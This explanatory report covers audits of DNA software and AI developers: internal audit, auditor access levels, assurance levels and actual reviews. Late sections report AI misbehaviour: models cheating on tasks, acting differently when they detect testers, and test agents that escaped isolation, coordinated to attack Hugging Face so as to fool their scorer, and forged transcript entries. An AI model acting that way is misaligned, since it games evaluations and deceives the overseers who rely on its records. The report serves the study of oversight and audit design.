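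Using the true number of contributors probably made the error rates look lower than they would be in casework, where nobody knows that number. New York's later audit used analysts' estimates. The analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and in several cases the software then wrongly excluded a contributor. That report argued that a trained analyst would notice odd intermediate results and repeat the analysis, but the laboratory did not test whether analysts do this.

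Some laboratories set a different kind of limit. New York, for instance, treated ratios between 0.001 and 1,000 as inconclusive. This keeps weak results out of court, but it would not exclude a ratio of 50,000 that the software wrongly gave an innocent person. Jin and colleagues consider extreme false positives common in difficult samples where an innocent person shares many DNA features with a true contributor.

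The study shows what ASB 018 permits, but an accreditation body might read the standard more strictly. Only Maryland claims compliance in its report. Three of the audits predate the standard, so it cannot have caused their weaknesses. This suggests, however, that laboratories could meet the new standard without changing their practices. Jin and colleagues estimate that about 100 such reports should exist in the United States, and those in private files may be better or worse than the ones studied. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses on this kind of evidence, which gives them detailed knowledge of the field and a professional stake in it. The study's findings concern the audits and do not establish how often STRmix is wrong in real cases.

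### Audit washing

Audit washing means using a weak or narrow audit to make a system or organisation look more trustworthy than the evidence warrants. It can happen without bad faith, since a laboratory may sincerely believe its audit was thorough and a judge may then rely on the word "compliant". In *U.S. v. Anderson* (2023), a federal court in Pennsylvania treated a genotyping program's compliance with the relevant standards, including those of the academy's board, as a reason to admit its results.

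The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. Defenders of auditing can reply that better rules, starting with a minimum scope for every audit, would prevent much of this. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards writers work out the least an auditor could do to satisfy each requirement, then specify the actions they want. For ASB 018, this could mean measuring error rates with analysts' own estimates of the number of contributors. A minimum helps only if it covers the important harms, and critics say New York City's audit law for hiring tools sets one that is too narrow.

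A second safeguard is to make auditors state what they left out. In the hiring example, a line reading "1,800 applications with career gaps not tested" would have alerted the bank at almost no cost to the software company. But people who see only a certificate, or hear a summary in court, may never learn of the exclusion, so it should appear wherever the conclusion does.

Auditors also need the freedom to add tests. The hiring auditor found the problem with career gaps by following up an entry in the cleaning log that no fixed list of tests would have covered. To make good use of this freedom, an auditor needs access to the records, time to pursue a lead and permission to report the result.

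Publication gives some protection even when an audit is poor. Jin and colleagues could criticise the five audits only because the laboratories had published the reports.

### Checklists or judgement

Fixed requirements make audits comparable. Maryland tested the software's error rates on 30 two-person and 17 five-person mixtures, while New York's later audit used 169 and 40. If the two reports give different error rates, a reader cannot tell whether the difference comes from the laboratories or the samples. Using the same test samples would remove much of that doubt.

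Specific standards are also easier to enforce. A regulator can check whether a laboratory ran a required test on 40 samples, but will struggle to prove that it failed to "consider" something. Jin and colleagues cite auditors of hiring systems who concluded from experience that a criterion has to describe something observable, so that the auditor can say clearly whether the auditee meets it.

The argument for relying on auditors' judgement is that systems and their uses differ. A laboratory that never analyses five-person DNA mixtures gains little from tests on them, while one that often handles samples from relatives needs tests that others could skip. Fixed tests also go out of date, and a developer who knows them in advance can tune a model to pass. The European standards have progressed slowly, which suggests that official checklists will often lag behind the technology. But judgement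 also needs safeguards, because an auditor who depends on the audited organisation for income may use that discretion to be lenient.

Jin and colleagues propose a way to avoid much of the conflict. A standard can require every laboratory to state the range of samples it intends to analyse, the error rates it will accept and the limits it draws from the results, while letting the laboratory choose the figures. A lenient laboratory could still accept a false negative rate of 20%, but it would have to say so in writing, and a defence lawyer could challenge the figure. The researchers also want people such as defence lawyers to help write the standards, because laboratories tend to prefer flexible wording.

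This approach suits cases where experts disagree about the right threshold or where the right threshold depends on how the system is used. Where a law or regulator has already chosen a measure, as with selection rates in hiring, it is better to fix both the calculation and the population, because auditees would otherwise choose the version that makes them look best. Auditors can report any further tests separately so that the required results stay comparable.

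## How internal audits work

The auditor of the job-scoring model needed the company's data-cleaning log to find the missing applications. Internal auditors start with access to such records, but they work for the organisation they audit. Their effectiveness therefore depends largely on whom they report to and who has to act on their findings.

In corporate governance, "internal audit" also refers more narrowly to a department whose job is to evaluate how well the company manages its risks and report to the board of directors. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for auditing a single product, while *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues for such a department.

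### Auditing one product before launch

Raji and colleagues, nearly all of them at Google, drew on aviation, medical devices and finance to design an internal audit procedure. They named it SMACTR after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The audit team checks a product against the company's own AI principles while engineers are still developing it.

| Stage | What the auditors need | What the stage produces | Who has to respond |
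|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Product requirements, the company's AI principles | Ethical review of the intended use, social impact assessment | The product team, which confirms the purpose and principles |
| Mapping | Records of earlier versions, an overview of the system, interviews | Map of the people involved, interview findings, first list of possible failures | Engineers and managers, who answer questions |
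| Artifact collection | Datasheets, model cards, design documents | Checklist of what exists and what is missing | The product team, which fills the gaps |
| Testing | The system and the list of possible failures | Test results, chart of risks by likelihood and severity | The engineers, who plan fixes in the next stage |
| Reflection | Everything from the earlier stages | Remediation plan, design history file, summary report | Leadership, which decides on the launch, and the engineers, who make the fixes |

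The worked example is an invented consultancy, Company X, with two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile, and the other wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

During scoping, the auditors consider who might use the software, whom it could harm and how badly, but do little work on the software itself. For the photo booth, the worst harm they foresee is that some customers feel excluded or dissatisfied. Errors in the screening tool could lead to a child's death or break up a family. An ethics review board, which should include independent experts and people from marginalised groups, records its view of each project.

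In the mapping stage, the auditors interview the people who built the system and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering technique that lists the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each. The booth might miss the smiles of autistic customers, or of people from cultures where a formal photograph calls for a serious face. The screening tool could overwhelm staff with false alarms, or it could miss a child in danger. Reducing one kind of error often increases the other, so the auditors ask which kind the team chose to reduce and why.

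The auditors then check which documents exist. If a datasheet or model card is missing, they can require the product team to write it, or draft it themselves. The booth's model was trained on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. CelebA's datasheet shows that 77.8% of the people pictured are 45 or younger. The model card warns that someone might misuse the detector by treating a smile as proof of happiness.

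The auditors focus their tests on the failures ranked highest in the analysis. They test the booth with images designed to confuse the detector and, in the story, find that it works less well for some under-represented groups. They run the screening tool on varied family profiles to see whether it has learned to associate risk with race or poverty. Both products also put privacy at risk, because one processes faces and the other children's records.

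In the final stage, the auditors and engineers write a remediation plan together. For the booth, they might retrain the model on more varied faces, turn the smile trigger off by default, and explain how the company protects the photographs. Company X could then approve the product. The screening project might stall, or the company might cancel it. For both projects, the design history file keeps the documents that let a later reader reconstruct the decisions.

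The case is fictional, so it shows how the documents fit together but not how many faults the procedure would catch in practice. The procedure also lacks a pass mark. Raji and colleagues ask how similar a model's performance has to be across groups, but leave the answer to future standards. Auditors who draft a missing model card or help design a fix may later have to judge their own work. The findings go to the company's leadership, who may have promised the client a launch date.

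### Why internal auditors report to the board

Companies deal with these conflicts by separating the jobs, usually under the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association. At the company that makes the job-scoring model, the first line would be the engineers and product managers, who build the model and are responsible for managing its risks. The second line, risk and compliance staff, would advise them, set rules such as requiring a gender test before every release, and challenge them when something looks wrong. The third line, internal auditors, would take no part in either job and would check whether the whole arrangement works.

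Suppose the compliance staff approve each release once they have a signed test report, without asking how many applications the test covered. The internal auditors should discover that this check is too weak, but they could not easily say so if they had designed it themselves.

Schuett explains that internal audit reports to the board because the board needs a way to check what executives tell it. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but its outside directors work part-time and get most of their information from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the company's risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that account, for example by pointing out flaws in the method behind it. If the head of audit answered to the product chief instead, the person with the most to lose from a bad report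 would control the auditor's budget and career. The board can also replace executives, so it has the power to act on audit findings.

That power can be uncertain in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, and most of the directors who had removed him then left. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a more elaborate arrangement at Anthropic, where the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters but an independent trust can appoint a majority of the directors. The trust's appointees may be more willing to act on an unwelcome audit report, but outsiders can't yet tell.

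### The case for internal audit at frontier developers

Schuett argues that some of a developer's risk management will be faulty because the available methods are weak, and that somebody should have the job of looking for the faults. Dangerous capabilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, users find ways around its safeguards, and there is little historical data for estimating risks.

Internal auditors could, for example, examine a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities. The developer may never test for some capabilities, or may get laboratory results that do not hold in real use. The people interpreting the results have often built the model and want to release it. A model might also behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Auditors could review how the company chooses its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations. With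 enough technical skill, they could test the model for deception themselves.

Internal auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. When Schuett wrote, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all contained commitments to pause if safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people who assess the safeguards have a strong reason to find them adequate. An auditor who attends meetings and interviews staff could discover whether these assessors are only completing the required steps without seriously evaluating the safeguards.

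Schuett suggests that internal audit could also serve as a contact for whistleblowers, which is a less common role. For example, an engineer might believe that a model shows early signs of seeking power, while a research lead threatens to fire anyone who objects to its release. The engineer could tell internal audit, which could take the matter to the board without sensitive details leaving the company.

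Internal audits could delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal auditors might have added weeks or months by finding flaws in the methods. He argues that rushing can also be expensive, and cites the $100 billion that Alphabet lost in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is not very persuasive, because investors were reacting to an embarrassing public error and might not react to a hidden safety risk at all. Schuett also warns that senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI.

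Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Well-run companies may be more willing to pay for auditors, so these findings do not establish how much the auditors contribute. Schuett's case for internal audit at frontier AI companies is plausible, but it relies on an analogy with these industries.

### Staffing, timing and access

Gomez and colleagues discuss how a frontier developer could organise an internal audit department, drawing mainly on auditing standards and experience elsewhere.

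An in-house team knows the company well and keeps sensitive information inside its security systems, but outsiders may doubt that the company can assess itself impartially. Auditors who come from the safety team may also end up reviewing controls they recently designed, so they need a cooling-off period. Outsourcing is quick to set up and looks more independent, but the company has to send sensitive information outside, and the audit firm may also be trying to sell it consultancy. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with outside specialists, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

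Gomez and colleagues favour a shared arrangement, in which a permanent head of audit inside the company brings in specialists for particular reviews. This requires more coordination and can lead to disputes over who owns a finding. It can also limit what the specialists see. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers about a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect most of the sensitive evidence. This protected Anthropic's secrets but made METR's conclusions depend on the answers being true.

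The timing of reviews involves a similar compromise. In most industries, auditors examine high-risk areas once a year, a schedule staff can plan for. Gomez and colleagues cite a rate of about one major model release every 110 days, so three could come out between annual audits. A company can order an extra review after an incident or a sudden jump in a model's abilities, but this takes six to eight weeks, provides only limited assurance, and occupies staff who may still be dealing with the incident. Continuous auditing uses software to check logs and access controls automatically and can detect a fault almost immediately. However, it is expensive to build, it gathers large amounts of sensitive data in one place, and the software itself needs auditing.

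The three levels of review suit different schedules. Governance changes slowly enough for annual audits, technical controls can be checked continuously, and models may need a new review after each major change. Updating the audit plan takes much less work than carrying out more audits, and Gomez and colleagues recommend doing it at least every quarter. They give the example of Anthropic, which in August 2025 reported cyberattacks in which people closely directed its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. An audit plan from that summer might have ranked the risk too low.

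Internal auditors are supposed to have unrestricted access to whatever they need. At a frontier developer, this could include the model's weights, and every additional person with access makes theft easier. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose tiers. General auditors would read policies, governance documents and staff records on ordinary company systems. A smaller group of technical evaluators would examine weights and red-teaming logs in a "clean room", an isolated computer environment that records everything they do and stops them from taking anything out. A company can also limit how long access lasts and how many queries are allowed. OpenAI did this when the research organisation Apollo Research studied the internal reasoning of its models o3 and o4-mini.

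Each restriction limits what the auditors can conclude. Under a tiered system, the head of audit may have to sign a report based partly on evidence that only the technical evaluators have seen.

### What AI companies have in place

Schuett found no public evidence of an internal audit function at any frontier developer, but noted that companies might have one without announcing it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) later scored one company 25% and four others 0% for having an internal audit function involved in AI governance. Low scores of this kind do not always mean that a practice is absent. When SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated companies' published safety frameworks in 2025, a zero meant that the framework did not mention the practice, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). A company with a good audit department would therefore also score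 zero if its framework left the department out.

Anthropic gives more detail in its summary of voluntary commitments, last updated in July 2026. It issues risk reports every three to six months, shares them with its board and the trust, and submits them to outside review. Employees can report possible breaches of its safety policy anonymously. The summary doesn't mention an internal audit function, but Anthropic holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, which requires internal audits of the AI management system, so it presumably conducts some. The standard doesn't require those auditors to report to the board.

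*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams by the end of 2026 and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by the end of January 2027. The monitoring teams would normally belong to the second line, alongside risk and compliance, so they would not replace internal audit.

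In Europe, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice addresses the reporting line. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers providers of models with systemic risk, and signing the Code is voluntary. Under the chapter's eighth commitment, as Gomez and colleagues summarise it, a signatory must make someone responsible for assuring the board, or an equivalent body, that its processes for managing systemic risk are adequate. The signatory decides how to organise and staff this work. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists the levels at which the Code allocates responsibility for risk: the board or another independent oversight body, the executives, the operating teams, and, "if available", internal and external assurance providers. A company can therefore sign the Code without having an internal audit department, but it must still make someone responsible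 for assurance.

The EU AI Act itself does not appear to require internal audit. Schuett finds no rules on it in the Act, and the Code would have had little reason to say "if available" if the law already made it compulsory. Verma and colleagues are inconsistent on this point, writing in one passage that the Act requires developers to establish an internal audit and in another that this is only a recommendation.

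### Private findings and early access

Outsiders distrust internal audits because the findings usually stay private and the auditors depend on the company for their jobs. Reporting to the board protects auditors from the executive whose work is under review, but it does not make them independent of the company as a whole. Raji and colleagues accept that internal auditors necessarily share an interest with the organisation they audit, and warn that audits can turn into reputation management.

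In return, internal auditors can examine training data and unfinished models that companies often protect as trade secrets. They can also act before a system harms anyone. An outside audit of the child abuse tool after its launch might document which families it had wrongly separated, but an internal audit could persuade the company not to build it.

A company is probably more likely to act on an audit finding if the fault would harm the company itself. A bank's directors want to hear about fraud because the bank loses the money. The directors of the job-scoring company have less reason to worry about a ratio of 0.76, because most of the harm falls on rejected applicants, who may never learn of it. The directors might accept the finding as accurate and release the model anyway. Many of the most serious risks from frontier models also fall mainly on people outside the company, so internal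 audit may not work as well for AI as it has in finance.

Raji and colleagues intend the documents from an internal audit to be usable by external auditors, who could start from the internal report instead of reconstructing the development process. For the job-scoring model, an external auditor would want the internal finding about the missing applications, the board's written reply and the date of the release. The auditor could then tell whether the board replied before the release, or at all, which testing the model could not reveal.

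## How external audits of AI developers work

The developer of a frontier model currently mostly decides whether an external review takes place, and it influences most of the later steps. For example, an external auditor has to negotiate for the data-cleaning log, which an internal auditor can usually demand. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually arrange external reviews through individually negotiated, confidential contracts and sometimes do not name the reviewers.

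### From contract to publication

The contract sets the audit's scope, meaning the questions, systems and often dates the auditor may examine. The developer has the most influence over the audit at this point. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a developer's evaluations or safety claims, add independent methods and supplement the developer's expertise. If the purpose is to confirm a claim, the developer has already chosen what the auditor will look at. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and to widen the scope if they find something unexpected. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for such contracts.

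The developer then supplies accounts, model versions and documents. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company by default gives outside testers models and information intended for release, and deeper access when it considers this necessary. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI gave some testers versions with fewer safeguards and let others read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before answering.

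Auditors have the most freedom during testing, when they usually apply their own methods, but the developer still controls how many queries they can send and how long they have. The EU's voluntary code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had a week or less. Evaluators with three weeks or less can rarely design new tests or repeat failed ones. The disadvantage of a longer period is that the developer may change the model before releasing it.

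Auditors also have to keep their test questions secret from the developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest planting distinctive marker text among the questions so that auditors can later check whether a model was trained on them. Auditors' own security matters too. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that a configuration error at Irregular, one of its outside testers, had let models reach the public internet during tests meant to be isolated from it.

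Auditors depend on the company to make staff available for interviews. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, says in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) that a million documents are no more use to an auditor than none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said.

The auditor then shows the company a draft so that it can correct factual errors and supply missing evidence. The company may also press for milder wording. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend recording the company's objections and the auditor's replies, and sending unresolved disputes to arbitration.

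The developer often controls publication too. Contract excerpts that OpenAI has published require testers to get its written approval before they publish. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and anything testers discover by using them, so a tester who finds a fault before release cannot publish it without OpenAI's approval. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results. Some secrecy also protects the public. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, summarises a Canadian proposal for "selective disclosure" (UK AISI), under which evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold material such as test questions about biological weapons.

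### What each kind of access can verify

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made the main early argument for giving auditors more than the ability to query a model. At that time, voluntary outside audits of the leading models were mostly limited to black-box access, in which the auditor sends inputs and observes outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the whole model, including its weights and the internal signals it computes while working, and train it further. Grey-box access allows some of this. Casper and colleagues also coined the term "outside-the-box access" for access to documents, code, training data and internal test results.

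| Access | A claim the auditor can verify | A claim the auditor cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model refused all 500 requests for help with a cyberattack | No wording would make the model help |
| Grey-box | On these prompts, the model gives a certain harmful reply a probability below one in a million | The model has no hidden trigger for harmful behaviour |
| White-box | A specified attack using the model's internals failed to make it help | The company ran its required tests before approving the release |
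| Documents and staff | The managers who approved the release had seen the failed tests | The released model behaves as the documents describe |

Black-box testing is weakest at finding rare failures. If a model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 answers, an auditor who samples 1,000 answers has about a 10% chance of seeing one. With grey-box access, the auditor can read the probability the model assigns to each next word and calculate how likely a particular harmful reply is, even if that reply never appears in testing.

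White-box access also makes the search for failures more efficient. The auditor can calculate gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the output, and use them to search for a prompt that defeats the safeguards. Further training can reveal abilities that the model has learned but normally does not display. Charnock and colleagues count some further training as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues say it requires white-box access or something very close to it, so two reports of "grey-box" testing may describe different methods.

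An auditor with only black-box access may be unable to tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter around it. The difference matters if someone steals the model, because the thief can run it without the filter.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access is the minimum for any informative audit. A system's responses to queries are direct evidence about it, and the same test works on systems with very different internal designs. This is compatible with the view of Casper and colleagues, who want deeper access in addition to queries. An auditor of the job-scoring model needed queries to find out how it treated career gaps and documents to find out why the company's test missed the problem.

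Outside evaluators' access has improved since 2024, but unevenly. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most still had only black-box access, though a few government institutes had seen chains of thought and internal documents.

### Secure rooms and tiered disclosure

Deeper access increases the risk that someone steals a model's weights or learns its weaknesses. Even the probabilities of output words can help an outsider work out a model's size and design.

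Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run any analysis they like through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. For access to documents, Charnock and colleagues describe arrangements from other industries: reading rooms on the company's premises, escorts, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of every file an auditor opens. In mergers, "clean teams" read a rival's confidential papers but take no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

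Brundage and colleagues add that a secure environment should hide the auditor's tests from the developer, which could otherwise prepare its models for the next audit. The non-profit OpenMined has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to test a system that keeps each side's information secret from the other, though only on small models that were not in commercial use.

Charnock and colleagues also sort disclosure into minimal, substantial and comprehensive tiers. For safeguards, a minimal disclosure lists the company's filters, a substantial one includes their error rates and the thresholds at which they block a request, and a comprehensive one lets auditors test the filters directly. For the company's own tests, a minimal disclosure only asserts the results, a substantial one describes the methods and sample sizes, and a comprehensive one includes full reports and transcripts.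 They suggest minimal information and black-box access for a minor update, and comprehensive information and white-box access when a model's abilities have increased sharply or a release depends on the result.

An auditor who receives only a minimal disclosure can report what the company claimed but cannot confirm it. For example, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings on GPT-5 did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR could report this assurance, but its readers still had to trust OpenAI.

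### Four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much readers can rely on an audit. The levels differ mainly in what the auditor must accept without verifying.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor assumes | Example of a conclusion | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | The company's statements are mostly true | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Early pilots done |
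| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, $1 million or more | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules for this product | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Possibly early 2027 |
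| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Nobody has compromised the chip supply or the cryptographic tools | The company has kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors have black-box access to several versions of one system and a limited set of internal documents. They can find obvious dangers and glaring discrepancies between the company's policies and its documents. At AAL-2, they get grey-box access, repeat some of the company's tests, interview staff from several departments and check that the model they tested is the one in use. This can expose carelessness or selective reporting, but a company that hid an entire project could still deceive them.

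AAL-3 auditors would have white-box access to every model and permission to investigate anything. AAL-4 draws on arms control and is designed for cases where the company may be trying hard to cheat. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-4 might be needed to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

They judged the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, infeasible at the time because the necessary technology and institutions did not exist. To rule out a secret training run, an AAL-3 auditor has to account for the company's computing power, which is technically difficult, and maintain automated monitoring for years. AAL-4 would also require tamper-evident logs, hardware that provides proof of what it has run, and unannounced inspections by several independent teams. When they set dates for both levels, they assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

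The costs and dates are rough estimates. Several of the researchers work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would presumably gain work if companies adopted the scheme. Still, the levels make it harder for a company to present three weeks of queries as a full inspection. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models.

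### Auditing the company, and findings that expire

Brundage and colleagues cite weak server security and unreleased models as reasons to audit whole companies, and add that safe parts can form an unsafe product. A model may refuse to write a complete piece of malware, but software that gives it tools and divides the job into small requests may still get it to write one. They also want auditors to examine the company's computing hardware, because records of chip use could point to a large training run that the company had not disclosed.

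METR piloted a company-level assessment in February and March 2026, which it summarized in *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model and answered a detailed questionnaire. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission, but could not make them withstand determined efforts to shut them down. The pilot covered internal models that an audit of released products would have missed, although part of its evidence came from the companies' own answers.

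Audit findings can also become outdated when the developer changes a product, for example by connecting the same model to a new tool or loosening a filter. Brundage and colleagues propose that a material change to the model version, safety settings or release method should flag or downgrade the company's certificate until an auditor has reviewed the change. In the hiring example, even repairing the empty date field would trigger a review, because it changes people's scores.

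It is hard to decide which changes to an AI system are large enough to invalidate an audit certificate. Developers update AI systems far more often than manufacturers redesign aircraft, and small changes in behaviour can add up. If every update counted, certificates would lapse constantly, but a loose rule would leave outdated ones in force. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new review.

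### Three reviews from 2025

Actual reviews have been narrower than these proposals. In the summer of 2025, METR assessed whether GPT-5 could create a catastrophic risk by escaping human control. METR used AI to review the model's reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). It also found many cases of the model cheating on tasks. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about factors that might have made the results misleading. The answers increased METR's confidence, but METR had not observed these factors itself.

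Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Apollo found low rates of deception but, as Charnock and colleagues report, was concerned that the model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. More time or fuller internal records might have helped Apollo to test this explanation.

The institute had a longer engagement with OpenAI. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a reposted company update, describes how the institute began testing GPT-5's and ChatGPT Agent's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The teams met roughly once a week, and OpenAI supplied special configurations and non-public testing resources. The institute found failures that outside attackers would have found harder to reproduce, and it retested the safeguards after OpenAI strengthened them.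 This arrangement suits the search for weaknesses, but it also brings testers close to the developer's staff, and the published account comes from OpenAI.

### METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI invited METR to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They published the results on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

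OpenAI limited METR's investigation to 26 June to 13 July, and METR looked almost entirely at the last week. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards and its plans to prevent a repeat. They also excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training, which METR wants investigations to cover, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI covered the events before and after the attack in a separate 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims.

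METR received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. It also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR could not search OpenAI's systems directly or query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. It took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had discovered a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents expected it to read their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI had not installed that check.

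This expectation led some agents to tamper with the evidence. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such false entries. The false entries METR found were all small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

The return visits gave METR better evidence. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out gaps in this set, and OpenAI provided a broader set of 1,196, which partly overlapped with the first. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages.

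METR could not read all this material in six days, so it relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Staff spot-checked the work and found errors, including a case where one agent had made up differences between datasets. METR also warned that it might not have noticed if the model had lied.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, whereas METR's private report contained more than 100. METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also edited the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. It acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgement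 during drafting, but it stood by its substantive conclusions. One reader, commenting on a LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted access like that of the US board that investigates transport accidents.

The findings about the attack are well supported, because METR could compare messages with transcripts and check how complete its collection was. They provide little evidence about whether OpenAI had adequate safeguards. An audit limited to released products would have missed the main model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype never intended for release.

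### Models that recognise their testers

METR studied records of what the agents did before anyone planned an outside investigation. In an ordinary test, the model may be able to tell who is asking. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can include the user's email address in the text the model reads.

*User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the non-profit laboratory Transluce, tested whether this information changes a model's behaviour. The researchers gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities. A quarter were well-known people in AI, a quarter were invented people at the same organisations, and the rest were celebrities from other fields and ordinary US residents.

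Claude Sonnet 5 was less confident with the well-known AI figures than with ordinary users. On average, its confidence that it would act as it had just said it would in an ethical dilemma was 1.4 percentage points lower, and its confidence that it could solve hard problems was 1.5 points lower. With the AI figures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded other answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. These differences are small but very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

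Some individuals had a larger effect. When the experiment used the identity of Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points, and it treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. Zhong and colleagues then tested her identity on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 of them, with a statistically significant drop in 16. In a full repeat of the experiment on another model, GLM-5.2, other people produced the largest shifts, so auditors cannot solve the problem by avoiding a few famous names.

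The models' reasoning rarely revealed the effect. In the main experiment, Claude mentioned the user's identity in 0.84% of the reasoning texts and the possibility that it was being tested in 1.5%. The older GLM-4.6 had mentioned the user in 64%, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%. Auditors who read a model's reasoning to check whether it is adapting to them, as METR did with GPT-5, may therefore learn less from the reasoning of newer models.

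An average shift of one or two points would not overturn most test results. The experiment also measured confidence, grading and responses to borderline requests. It did not establish that models hide dangerous abilities from auditors. Claude refused well-known AI figures about as often as it refused other users. But many safety tests use invented names and companies, so they could miss behaviour that appears only with real, important people. Auditors can at least repeat a test under several identities, including an ordinary customer's, and report how much the results vary.

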